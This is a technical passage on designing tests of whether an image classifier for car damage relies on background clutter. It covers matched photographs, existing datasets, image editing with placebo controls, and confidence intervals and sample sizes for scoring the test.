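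Collecting the test set from the web can bring back source confounding. A search for intact cars may mostly return sales adverts and a search for wrecks may mostly return auction listings, and each site has its own image sizes and compression. A 2018 damage classifier by De Deijn is a likely example. Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai report that it used 16,185 pictures of undamaged vehicles and 1,007 of damaged ones. Stanford Cars, a public collection of web pictures for recognising car models, also has exactly 16,185 pictures, so the whole undamaged class very probably came from there. A developer who has to use the web should fill every cell from one site, such as a used-car marketplace that lists both damaged and intact cars, though sellers may still photograph the two differently.

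### The same car in several places

The strongest design uses the same undamaged car in every place. The developer drives it from the bare wall to the street, the supermarket and the yard on one day, and photographs it with the same phone from the same positions. One position might be four metres from the front left corner, with the camera at chest height. The car's make, age, paint and any scratch that the inspection missed stay the same, so they cannot be the reason if the classifier labels the car undamaged at the wall and damaged in the yard.

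Light and dirt can still change during the day. The developer can vary the order of the places from car to car, so that the yard isn't always last, and can return to the first place at the end to photograph the car again. The developer can also take two pictures a few seconds apart from each position. If the classifier often changes its answer between those two, a change between the wall and the yard is much weaker evidence that the surroundings affected the answer.

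Reflections are harder to deal with, because shiny paint mirrors whatever is around the car. Moving the car into the yard changes the reflections on its doors as well as the background, and a classifier that has learned to look for damage might mistake those reflections for dents. Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai ran into this problem when they filmed 50 undamaged and 50 damaged vehicles in a light street, a brightly lit lane for inspecting vehicles. Their program correctly identified 14 dents but reported another 43 that did not exist. It had cropped each picture to the vehicle first, so background clutter is unlikely to explain the errors, which they attribute to strong light and reflections combined with low resolution.

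A developer can test whether the background or reflections cause the false alarms by moving the clutter and leaving the car in place. Pallets and bins behind the car appear in the background but are mostly not reflected in the side that faces the camera. If they are behind the photographer instead, that side reflects them and the background stays plain. False alarms only in the first arrangement suggest that the background is the cause, and false alarms only in the second suggest that reflections are. Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai also suggest polarizing filters, which remove some reflections before the camera records them. In this test, comparing pictures taken from the same spot with and without the filter would show whether the false alarm depends on glare.

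The design also needs damaged cars, to rule out a classifier that calls every car damaged. The simplest control is a damaged car of the same model, photographed at the same places. A better one, which requires a body shop's help, is to photograph one car at each place before and after its repair, so that the same car fills all four cells. The two rounds can't take place on the same day, and fresh paint may reflect more light, but few other methods come as close to changing only the damage. Cars that can still be driven have lighter damage than most junkyard wrecks, so the classifier may miss it in every setting. The damaged cars would then provide little information about the background's effect.

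The developer then repeats the route with many cars, since pictures of one car are not independent evidence.

### Using existing collections of car photographs

SOCAR is the most useful raw material among the car collections discussed here, because its intact and damaged cars come from the same source. The car-sharing company behind it requires customers to photograph its cars through an app, for instance before and after a trip, after an accident or during a repair. The main set has 2,000 pictures of clean, undamaged exteriors, 2,000 of defects such as scratches and dents, and 1,759 of dirty exteriors. The cars stand in indoor car parks or on roads, which is close to the everyday settings the test needs.

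The dataset would still have weaknesses as a test set. Before any person saw the pictures, Seo and colleagues used software to discard those that looked unlike the labelled examples, which may have removed the most unusual surroundings. They also deleted pictures with detectable faces or bodies, so busy streets are probably rare. The settings could differ between damaged and intact cars even though the pictures came from the same app, since customers may photograph damage at the roadside and intact cars in a parking bay. A developer would need to label the backgrounds and compare them across the two classes.

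Seo and colleagues also provide test sets for rain and snow. They trained a ResNet-50 (a larger version of the ResNet-18) to separate damaged cars from undamaged ones. It scored 91.9% on the ordinary test pictures and between 78.0% and 87.1% on the four weather sets. The lowest score was on the snowy-day set, which has 1,009 undamaged cars and 136 damaged ones, and it amounts to 252 mistakes. At most 136 of those were missed damaged cars, so at least 116 undamaged cars, or 11.5% of them, were wrongly labeled damaged. Labeling every car in this set undamaged would have scored 88.1%.

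Snow covers the car as well as the ground, so these errors do not show that the network relies on the background. Errors like these are why the protocol has to record weather and dirt. Seo and colleagues trained a second network on all 14 of SOCAR's classes, including dirt and car-wash foam, and it scored 89.3% on the same snowy pictures. A separate label for dirt may have helped it stop confusing dirt with damage, though the extra training pictures may also have helped.

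CarDD can supply pictures only for the damaged cells. Its labels are unusually careful. Five insurance experts and fifteen trained annotators marked the damage, and the experts checked every picture. It also records the shooting angle, which makes matching easier. But Wang and colleagues gathered most of their candidates with a classifier they had trained on 500 hand-picked pictures of damaged cars. If that classifier responded partly to junkyards, it would have missed damaged cars in clean places, which a developer needs for the other conflict cell.

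Larger collections exist for recognising car models. CompCars has 136,728 pictures of whole cars, and BRCars has 300,325 pictures of exteriors and interiors. Their labels give the car's model but not its condition, so a developer would have to inspect each picture for damage, and a photograph may not show all of it.

### ObjectNet and Spurious ImageNet

Researchers have built test sets of real photographs for general object classifiers in several ways, and the difficulties they met can inform the car test. Most of this work concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web pictures whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

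For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions covered the room, the viewpoint and how to turn the object, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. *FOCUS* (2021), a later study of objects in unusual settings, gives the main result as a 40–45% drop in accuracy on ObjectNet for models trained on ImageNet. That figure describes the models of 2019 and is no guide to current ones.

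The background, viewpoint and rotation all differ between ImageNet and ObjectNet, so the size of the drop does not show how much the background contributed. Ali Borji's 2020 reanalysis identified another difference. ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, and the original test had given the networks the whole scene. When Borji gave them only the part with the labelled object, they recovered some of the lost accuracy, though he agreed that they still did badly. Comparing accuracy on the everyday car photographs with the 95% validation score is therefore a weak test of the clutter rule, since almost everything about the pictures has changed. Comparing it with accuracy on matched photographs in tidy places is much more informative.

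In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested the cue by itself instead. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, so they collected pictures of feeders without hummingbirds and checked whether networks still labelled them "hummingbird". A picture of an intact car in a cluttered yard is the same kind of test, because it shows the clutter without the damage.

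To find the cues, the team split a network's evidence for each class into components and generated an image that strongly activated each one. One person marked the components that mainly showed something other than the class, and 322 remained after a second person checked them. For 100 of these, the team searched a collection of nine million photographs and selected 75 pictures for each. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the cue but not the object. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 pictures.

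Its score is the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a randomly chosen one of a feeder. A network that ignores the feeder should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, averaged 0.803 over the 100 cues when trained only on the standard ImageNet, and 0.910 when first trained on a version with many more classes. The best averages among the standard 1,000-class models were about 0.92, but some cues remained a serious problem, such as the American flag for "flagpole".

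These scores are limited by how Neuhaus and colleagues chose the pictures. They kept a picture only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it. The set is good at exposing the fault, but it can't show how often a network would misclassify an ordinary picture of a bird feeder. It may also be harder for those four networks and their close relatives than for others, and one of the four was a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L. If a developer collected fifty intact cars and kept only those the classifier labeled as damaged, the false-alarm rate would be 100%, whatever rule the classifier had learned.

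Later tests added CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can choose the class name that best fits a new picture. *From What to How* (2025), which included 50 of Neuhaus and colleagues' cues, found that CLIP models were more robust to misleading cues than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for cues that mislead CLIP models in particular. They downloaded recent wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each kind of animal, they compared photographs on two backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The resulting set, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs in the easier group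 and 5,926 in the harder one.

One CLIP model identified 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table gives the overall results for that model and some others.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
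| ViT-B/32 | LAION2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

The three LAION2B rows are ordered from the smallest model to the largest, and the drop is smaller for larger models. More training data did not reliably reduce the drop, but better-filtered data such as DataComp generally did.

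The 30-point drop in the first row is probably too large. Wang and colleagues ran that model on the photographs, kept only the animals on which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and used the background with the highest accuracy as the easier group and the one with the lowest as the harder group. Even if backgrounds made no difference, some groups would contain harder photographs by chance, and this procedure would select them. Models of the same size with other training data dropped by 22 to 24 points, which is better evidence because they weren't used in the selection. But photographs that are hard for one CLIP model for reasons other than the background, such as a half-hidden animal, are likely to be hard for other CLIP models too.

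Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that the two groups also differ in viewpoint, scale and pose. For example, the easier background for flamingos is water and the harder one is sky, so many of the harder pictures presumably show birds in flight, with a different outline and perhaps further away. Agarwal and colleagues used their own heatmap method to estimate how many errors the background caused. The CLIP model they examined misclassified 32.1% of the easier group and 46.6% of the harder group, but they traced only 6.23% and 7.26% of the errors to the background, so by their estimate it explains little more than one point of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on the background can't fully explain the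 gaps on CounterAnimal.

The objection about pose and distance is sound, but the estimate of one point is probably too low. Heatmaps can't mark a missing cue, so if a model fails to recognise a polar bear because there is no snow, the method may attribute the error to the animal. The background could therefore account for anywhere from very little to most of the drop on CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal, with the common backgrounds for training and the uncommon ones for testing, so pose and distance could affect its results too. Matching pose and distance across the photographs would narrow the range. This is hard with wild animals, but a car can be parked at the same angle and distance from the camera in every place.

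## Editing and generating test images

Most junkyard wrecks can't be driven, so a damaged car in a clean setting is much harder to photograph than an intact car in a car park. Editing software can produce that picture in minutes and put the same car in front of fifty backgrounds. But an edit nearly always changes more than the developer intended. When Sriuma replaced the junkyard with a white gradient, the edit also gave the car a new outline, probably removed its shadow, and produced a new file.

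### Cutting out the car and pasting it elsewhere

The developer first makes a mask by marking which pixels belong to the car, either by hand or with software that outlines objects. The developer then copies the pixels inside the mask onto a photograph of another place and softens the outline. This keeps the car's paint, its angle to the camera and any damage inside the mask the same.

Other flaws in the edit can go unnoticed. A thin rim of the junkyard may remain around the car, the shadow beneath it may be missing, and the light may come from the wrong side for the new scene. The junkyard also remains visible through the windows and in reflections on the doors, so a classifier that relies on clutter may still detect some. Loose damage is harder to handle. If the mask leaves out a hanging bumper or the broken glass under a door, the edit removes part of the damage and makes "undamaged" a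 more reasonable answer.

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues published ImageNet-9, an early large measurement of this kind. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted each one onto a background from another picture of the same class and onto a background from a picture of a random class. Networks did worse with the random-class backgrounds. Clumsy edges alone can't easily explain the difference, because both versions contain a pasted object. A comparison with the original photographs would have mixed the effect of the background with that of the pasting.

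Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports a similar swap on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Replacing the background changed 13.1% of an ordinarily trained network's answers. Retraining on pictures with randomly chosen backgrounds reduced this to 1.5%. Every Waterbirds picture is already a bird cut out and pasted onto a separate background, so the swap introduces no new kind of edge. Sriuma's training data appear from the post to have been ordinary photographs, so a pasted outline would be new to that classifier.

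### Filling in the background with a generative model

A generative model can generate the new background instead. In inpainting, the developer masks the area to replace and describes what should go there, and the model fills it in to blend with the rest of the image. This usually gives better edges and shadows than pasting, but the model may also alter the car.

Alavi compared three ways of editing on 200 pictures from each of several benchmarks. InstructPix2Pix, a model that redraws a picture according to a written instruction, altered the main object in 75% to 81% of its edits on the three benchmarks where the change could be measured, one of which consists of car pictures. A second model checked whether the object was unchanged, but 81.4% of the car edits it accepted had altered the car. An edit may straighten a wrecked car's bumper, and a classifier that then answers "undamaged" would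 be right.

Protecting the object's pixels almost eliminated this problem. Alavi either pasted the original object back after the edit or allowed the model to paint only outside the object's mask. However, many edits still failed to change the background as intended. On Waterbirds, the checking model accepted 92.5% of the inpainting edits as following the instruction, but the background had reached the intended type in only 53% of those accepted. If a developer tries to move a damaged car from a junkyard to a showroom and the edit only tidies the junkyard slightly, a classifier that relies on clutter will still label the car "damaged" and appear sound.

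*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a diffusion classifier on images with altered backgrounds. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to classify a picture: it adds noise to the picture, predicts that noise under each candidate caption, and picks the caption with the smallest error. The test used 20 classes from ImageNet-B, a collection of pictures with several versions of each background.

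| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Regenerated from a caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The diffusion classifier lost about 15 points with conflicting colour and about 19 with conflicting texture, while OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. (The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, which doesn't match its table.) Fathi and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring rule. The diffusion classifier adds up its error over the whole picture, so a large background strongly affects the score.

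In the caption row, regenerating the background without trying to mislead the classifiers still lowered the diffusion classifier's score by 6.5 points and OpenCLIP's by 3.0. The conflicting texture lowered them by a further 12.6 and 4.4 points, which is probably closer to the texture's own effect than the full drop from the original photographs. Regeneration can also raise scores. In the class-name row, both classifiers did better than on the original photographs, presumably because the generator painted a typical setting for each class and so strengthened the cue. For the car test, the instruction should therefore describe only the place, such as "an empty showroom", because mentioning a wreck could bring the debris back.

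### Rendering the scene from a 3D model

A renderer computes a picture from a digital model of the car, the place and the lights. CrashCar101, by Parslov, Riise and Papadopoulos (2024), uses a renderer to make training data for damage detection. Their program automatically damages 3D car models, then renders them with labels that mark the damaged pixels. The same approach could fill all four cells with one car, by rendering it with and without a dent in a junkyard and in a showroom.

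Rendering gives the most control. The camera and the dent stay fixed while the program recomputes shadows and reflections for the new setting. A developer can also put a showroom behind the car while the paint still reflects a junkyard. This separates the effects of reflections and background more cleanly than moving pallets around a real car.

Simulated dents may lack the torn edges and flaking paint of real ones, and every rendered car may be too unlike the photographs the classifier was trained on. Before using the conflict cells, the developer should check that the classifier does well on rendered wrecks in junkyards and rendered intact cars in showrooms. If it fails there, its results in the conflict cells are weak evidence of how it classifies photographs.

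### Showing only the car or only the surroundings

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) combine object-only and background-only tests, like those on the plant pictures, into a single score by subtracting accuracy on cue-only pictures from accuracy on object-only pictures. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole picture.

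A positive score means the network does better with the object alone than with the background alone. The PlantVillage network tested separately on leaves and backgrounds would score 73 points. A classifier that is 95% accurate with either the car or the background alone scores zero, whichever it follows when the two disagree.

Whatever fills the removed area is also part of the test. A wreck on plain grey is a damaged car on a clean background, so for the car classifier the "object-only" picture already belongs to a conflict cell. If the car is cut out of a junkyard photo instead, the outline of the hole may still reveal a crumpled bonnet. A rectangular hole hides the outline but removes more of the junkyard. Masking can't isolate a tint or a resolution trace.

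Dembinsky and colleagues also give a reason to prefer such tests to heatmaps: a network's heatmaps can improve considerably while its accuracy hardly does. When they trained some networks so that their heatmaps would fall on the object, the share of heat on the object rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on object-only views raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

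### How PEEL proposes and tests a shortcut

If the classifier changes its answer after an edit, the developer needs to know how often it also does so after a placebo edit, one that is equally drastic but keeps the same type of background, before attributing the change to the background. Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), shows how much the choice of placebo matters.

PEEL can start from a list of suspected cues or, in a version called MD-PEEL, from the classifier's own mistakes. The second version works as follows:

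1. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and 500 training pictures that it gets right by the widest margin. The margin is the class's raw score minus the score of its rival.
2. Have one model write a caption for every picture, and have CLIP measure which words from the captions fit one group better than the other.
3. Have a language model merge the differences into hypotheses such as "a forest background", and drop any that concern the object itself.
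4. Remove the suspected cue from 100 of the wide-margin pictures and add it to 100 of the troublesome ones.
5. Measure how far the margin moves, and compare this with the movement after edits that should not matter.

The two groups can differ sharply. On Waterbirds, 93% of the troublesome land birds were on water, and none of the wide-margin ones were. PEEL then retrains the classifier on pictures in which the confirmed cue varies at random, and looks again. (Fixing one cue can make a classifier lean harder on another, which matters when interpreting a pass.)

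The first control edits, a slight change in brightness and a slight blur, were too small to compare with a full background swap. The wide-margin pictures have extreme scores, so almost any large edit lowers them, just as it raises the scores of the troublesome pictures. On Waterbirds, swapping a water scene for another water scene lowered the margin by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the network's raw scale, while swapping it for a land scene lowered it by 8.6 to 9.1. The background therefore did matter, but a test that compares a full swap only with a change in brightness could make an irrelevant cue appear to matter.

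Alavi measured how often this happened by treating placebos as if they were real edits. Alavi then repeated the tests with a same-operation placebo, which was either another background of the same type or the same watermark in another position.

| Test | Brightness and blur only | Same-operation placebo added |
|---|---|---|
| Placebos wrongly confirmed | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Real edits confirmed in the first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
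| Edits still confirmed after retraining to ignore the cue | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The better placebo removed the false confirmations and kept all the first-round findings. Alavi added it after seeing the main results, so it was not part of the planned experiment. The new test may also be too strict and miss weak cues. About one placebo comparison in twenty should look significant by chance at the 5% level, but none of the 128 did.

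Measuring the margin also helps when several shortcuts lead to the same answer. In another experiment, Alavi planted eight cues at once. Randomising one cue seldom changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed answers revealed none of the cues in three runs out of five, while measuring margins revealed all eight. A developer editing car pictures should therefore record the score for "damaged" as well as the answer.

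### A pre-registered target with a mixed result

Alavi pre-registered a target that PEEL would confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five benchmarks, and that at least half of its confirmed hypotheses would name a true shortcut. Under the strict rule, a hypothesis had to contain a word from a fixed list, and PEEL succeeded on two benchmarks. "Watermarks" failed this rule because the list had only "watermark". Under a more lenient rule, also written in advance, plurals counted too, and PEEL succeeded on four. The five-benchmark result comes from a single run.

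The plurals are a trivial reason to fail, but I give the lenient result less weight because it doesn't show that PEEL can find unknown shortcuts. On three of the benchmarks, a language model matched each hypothesis to one of a few edits that Alavi had already built for the known cues. When a generative editor made the edits instead, retraining helped less on all three.

PEEL also needs classifier errors to work from. On one version of a dog-breed benchmark, the held-out pictures came from the same places as the training pictures, and the classifier made at most five errors per class. None of the hypotheses PEEL confirmed in that run matched the list. Sriuma's validation set has the same problem, because its conflict cells are nearly empty. The classifier's errors there might be on blurred photographs or faint scratches, so PEEL could miss the clutter altogether.

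### Checking the edits themselves

Software can check where a picture has changed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of models that answer questions about images. The program outlines the object to be edited, aligns the old and new pictures, and marks each pixel whose colour or local structure has changed noticeably. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. It retries each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and discards the rest.

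These limits would be far too loose for the car test, where the edit should change the background and leave the car alone. A dent may cover less than 1% of the car, so an edit could remove it and still change far less than 30% of the protected area. If the background is pasted in, the developer can require that no pixel well inside the car's outline changes at all. Relighting the car changes those pixels, so someone has to check the damage by eye.

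A developer can also run the unedited picture through the same tool, asking it to replace the junkyard with a junkyard, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Alavi used this as the placebo for generated backgrounds. The placebo pictures need checking too, because on the car benchmark the regenerated background changed type in up to 23% of accepted pictures, according to a trained background detector.

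Automatic checks also make mistakes. Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change a classifier's answers, using CLIP to check whether the object was intact. The network learned to paint over the object, and in two experiments CLIP accepted 79.4% and 92.2% of the edits that had altered the object. A different CLIP-based check, which compared the object's apparent class with its label, rejected 2% to 14% of unedited pictures.

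People should therefore inspect a random sample of the accepted edits. Alavi used only automatic audits. For the car test, two people could look at each edited picture, without seeing the classifier's answer, and judge whether the car is damaged and whether the place is cluttered. Including some unedited photographs would show how often the inspectors make mistakes.

Sample size limits what an audit can establish. If inspectors find no bad edits among 50, the true share of bad edits could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. PEEL discards a type of edit if this upper limit exceeds 15%, which allows at most three bad edits in 50.

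### Correcting for bad edits that slip through

Alavi's certificate combines the audit with the test results. It gives an upper limit on the classifier's error rate on correctly edited pictures. For a single type of edit, the limit is

error on edited pictures ≤ (*e* + *m*₁) + (*c* + *m*₂) / (1 − *d*)

Here *e* is the error rate on unedited pictures, *c* is the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's answer, and *d* is the audit's upper limit on the share of bad edits. The terms *m*₁ and *m*₂ allow for sampling error.

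The first part covers pictures that the classifier already got wrong. A correct edit doesn't change the label, so the classifier can make a new error only by changing its answer. The second part covers those changes. Dividing by 1 − *d* allows for the worst case, in which all the changed answers came from correct edits.

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of 1,000 unedited pictures wrong and changes its answer on 12% of 1,000 accepted edits, and inspectors find nothing wrong with another 50 accepted edits. For 95% confidence in the whole statement, each of its three parts needs a stricter confidence level, which makes *d* 7.9% and each allowance for chance 4.5 points. The limit is 9.5% + 16.5% / 0.921, or about 27%, compared with 17% from adding 5% and 12%. In Alavi's own check on bird photographs, the certificate held in all 20 cases, but its limits were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured values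 were 1.6% to 1.8%.

The calculation also assumes that acceptance doesn't depend on what is in the picture. If the generator fails more often on badly crushed cars, the accepted edits will mostly show light damage, and the limit won't hold for wrecks in general. The developer must not have used the test pictures to find the shortcut. The limit covers only the kinds of edit in the test, so a shortcut that none of the edits changed would go undetected.

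### Planting a shortcut to test the test

A developer can check the whole procedure on classifiers whose faults are known. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this for FastDiME, a generator that adds or removes a suspected cue. FastDiME adds some noise to a picture, then removes it step by step while a second classifier, trained to recognise the cue, steers the result. From about halfway through, it also resets any area that has barely changed to the original picture, which keeps the edit small. FastDiME edited 1,000 face pictures in 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the older method it builds on.

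To calibrate the test, Weng and colleagues built three training sets for each task, with the cue in 100%, 75% or 50% of the pictures with the target label. The 50% set was balanced, so the cue did not predict the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, flipped the cue in the test pictures, and measured the average absolute change in the network's confidence. If the test works, this value should be highest for the network trained on the 100% set and lowest for the one trained on the 50% set.

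| Task and planted cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The scores are in the right order in all four rows, but their size is harder to interpret. The heart network trained on balanced data scored 0.12, almost the same as the lung network trained with the strongest shortcut. A score of 0.13 for a car classifier could therefore mean a severe shortcut or none, unless the developer has planted shortcuts in car pictures for comparison. On the skin pictures, the 75% and 50% networks scored so close together that the test could hardly distinguish a moderate shortcut from none.

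Keeping the sign of each change gives a better zero point. On the three medical tasks, the average signed change for the balanced networks was between −0.04 and −0.01, so most of the movement in the last column cancelled out. The signed results also show why a cue should be tested by both adding and removing it. For the lung network trained at 100%, adding a drain changed its confidence by 0.22 on average and removing one changed it by 0.04, so testing only removal would have missed most of the effect.

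The generator can also learn the shortcut. If it has seen pacemakers mainly in patients with enlarged hearts, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the steering classifier for the medical pictures only on patients with a disease. For cars, this would mean training it only on damaged ones, but Sriuma has hardly any pictures of damaged cars in clean places. A generator trained on Sriuma's two collections might also repair the car when it changes a junkyard into a showroom.

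### A placebo for the white gradient

The white-gradient edit needed a control image made with the same Photoshop steps. Sriuma could have cut out the same wreck with the same mask, pasted it onto a different junkyard, and saved the file with the same settings. The wreck would still have the same cut edges and no shadow, but the background would be cluttered.

If the classifier labelled the wreck "damaged" in the second junkyard and "undamaged" on the gradient, the pasting and saving could not easily explain the difference. If it labelled the wreck "undamaged" both times, the edit itself would be the more likely cause. The placebo is especially important because Sriuma started from a wreck that the classifier had labelled correctly. Any edit that changed the label, for whatever reason, would have changed it to "undamaged", which is also what the clutter rule predicts.

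A white gradient is brighter and blanker than most real places, so it would help to add a version with a plain gradient in the junkyard's average colour. If only the white version changes the classifier's answer, brightness is a better explanation than tidiness. A photograph of a real, empty showroom would show whether the effect carries over to the kind of background in the stock photographs.

The same edits work in reverse for intact cars. Sriuma could paste a car from a stock photograph into a junkyard and, as the placebo, into a second showroom. A false alarm only in the junkyard would again point to the background. The junkyard image would also be the first picture in the empty cell, but it would be a poor substitute for a photograph of a car in a real car park because the paint would still reflect studio light.

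## Scoring the test and choosing its size

Suppose a developer fills all four cells with real photographs, 100 per cell, each of a different car, and runs the classifier on them. The table gives invented figures for the share of cars in each cell that the classifier labeled "damaged".

| | Clean background | Cluttered background | Effect of clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged car | 4% | 62% | +58 points |
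| Damaged car | 41% | 95% | +54 points |
| Effect of damage | +37 points | +33 points | |

The average effect of clutter is (58 + 54) / 2 = 56 percentage points, and that of damage is (37 + 33) / 2 = 35 points. A classifier that followed the damage rule without error would show a damage effect of 100 points and a clutter effect of 0, and one that followed the clutter rule without error would show the reverse. This classifier uses both cues, but clutter changes its answers more than damage does.

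In the agreement cells, the classifier is right on 96% of the intact cars with clean backgrounds and 95% of the damaged cars in clutter, so an in-distribution test would give it about 95.5% and would not reveal the fault. In the conflict cells, it is right on only 38% and 41%.

The two average effects differ by 21 points, which is also the difference between the rate of "damaged" answers for clutter without damage (62%) and for damage without clutter (41%). That comparison depends on what the developer photographed. With the same classifier, the 41% would probably be lower if the damaged cars had only light scratches, and the 62% would probably be lower if the car park were tidier.

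The last number to compute is the interaction, which is the effect of clutter on damaged cars minus its effect on undamaged ones, or 54 − 58 = −4 points. It is needed because very different rules can have the same average effects. A classifier that answers "damaged" only if the car is damaged and the background is cluttered has average effects of 50 points for clutter and 50 for damage, and so does one that answers "damaged" if either is true. But the first has an interaction of +100 and the second has one of −100. At −4, the effects of the two cues roughly add. With 100 cars per cell, though, the margin of error on the interaction is about ±15 points, so a moderate interaction is still possible.

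### How precise the rates are

Another 100 cars would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives a formula equivalent to

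limits = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of photographs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 62 false alarms in 100 photographs, the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. For the 4% in the clean cell, it runs from about 2% to 10%.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly in small tests. Sriuma's 95.08% may represent 58 correct answers out of 61. For that result, the familiar formula gives an impossible upper limit of 100.5%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 98%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval performed well. Miller (2024),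 in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the familiar formula for language-model tests. The choice hardly matters with thousands of questions, but few developers will photograph that many cars.

The interval from 87% to 98% covers only sampling error, for pictures drawn in the same way as Sriuma's validation images. If Sriuma had 6,100 such images and the classifier got 5,800 right, the interval would shrink to about 94.5% to 95.6%, but it would still apply to a collection made up mostly of wrecks in junkyards and intact cars in stock photographs. A classifier with any accuracy in that range could still have a false-alarm rate of 62% in car parks.

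The interval also applies to only one trained network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The networks did equally well on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently in tests designed to expose a particular weakness. A developer who retrains the car classifier therefore has to repeat the four-cell test, even if the training data haven't changed. To learn whether the data tend to produce the fault, the developer has to train and test several networks. In their study of planted cues, Dagaev and colleagues averaged results over ten training runs for each pair of classes.

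### What zero false alarms rule out

If the classifier raises no false alarms on 30 intact cars in car parks, the familiar formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the classifier could never fail. But a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of *r* has a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁿ of getting *n* cars right in a row. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

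because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 0 of 30, a true rate of about 10% is still possible at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 60 cars without a false alarm, and ruling out 1% takes about 300.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the use. A garage that checks 20 cars a day may tolerate 10%, but at that rate a car-sharing company that checks 10,000 intact cars a day would get 1,000 false alarms. McGrath and Burke (2024) argue in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that for rare events, the margin of error should be judged relative to the proportion itself. A margin of 2 points is small for a rate of 62%, but if the true rate is 1%, the estimate could be 3%, three times the true rate.

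### How many cars to photograph

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two cells with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cars needed in each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 · [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 combines the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 4% in clean places.

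| Rate in cluttered places | Gap | Cars needed per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 20 points | 44 |
| 14% | 10 points | 125 |
| 9% | 5 points | 378 |

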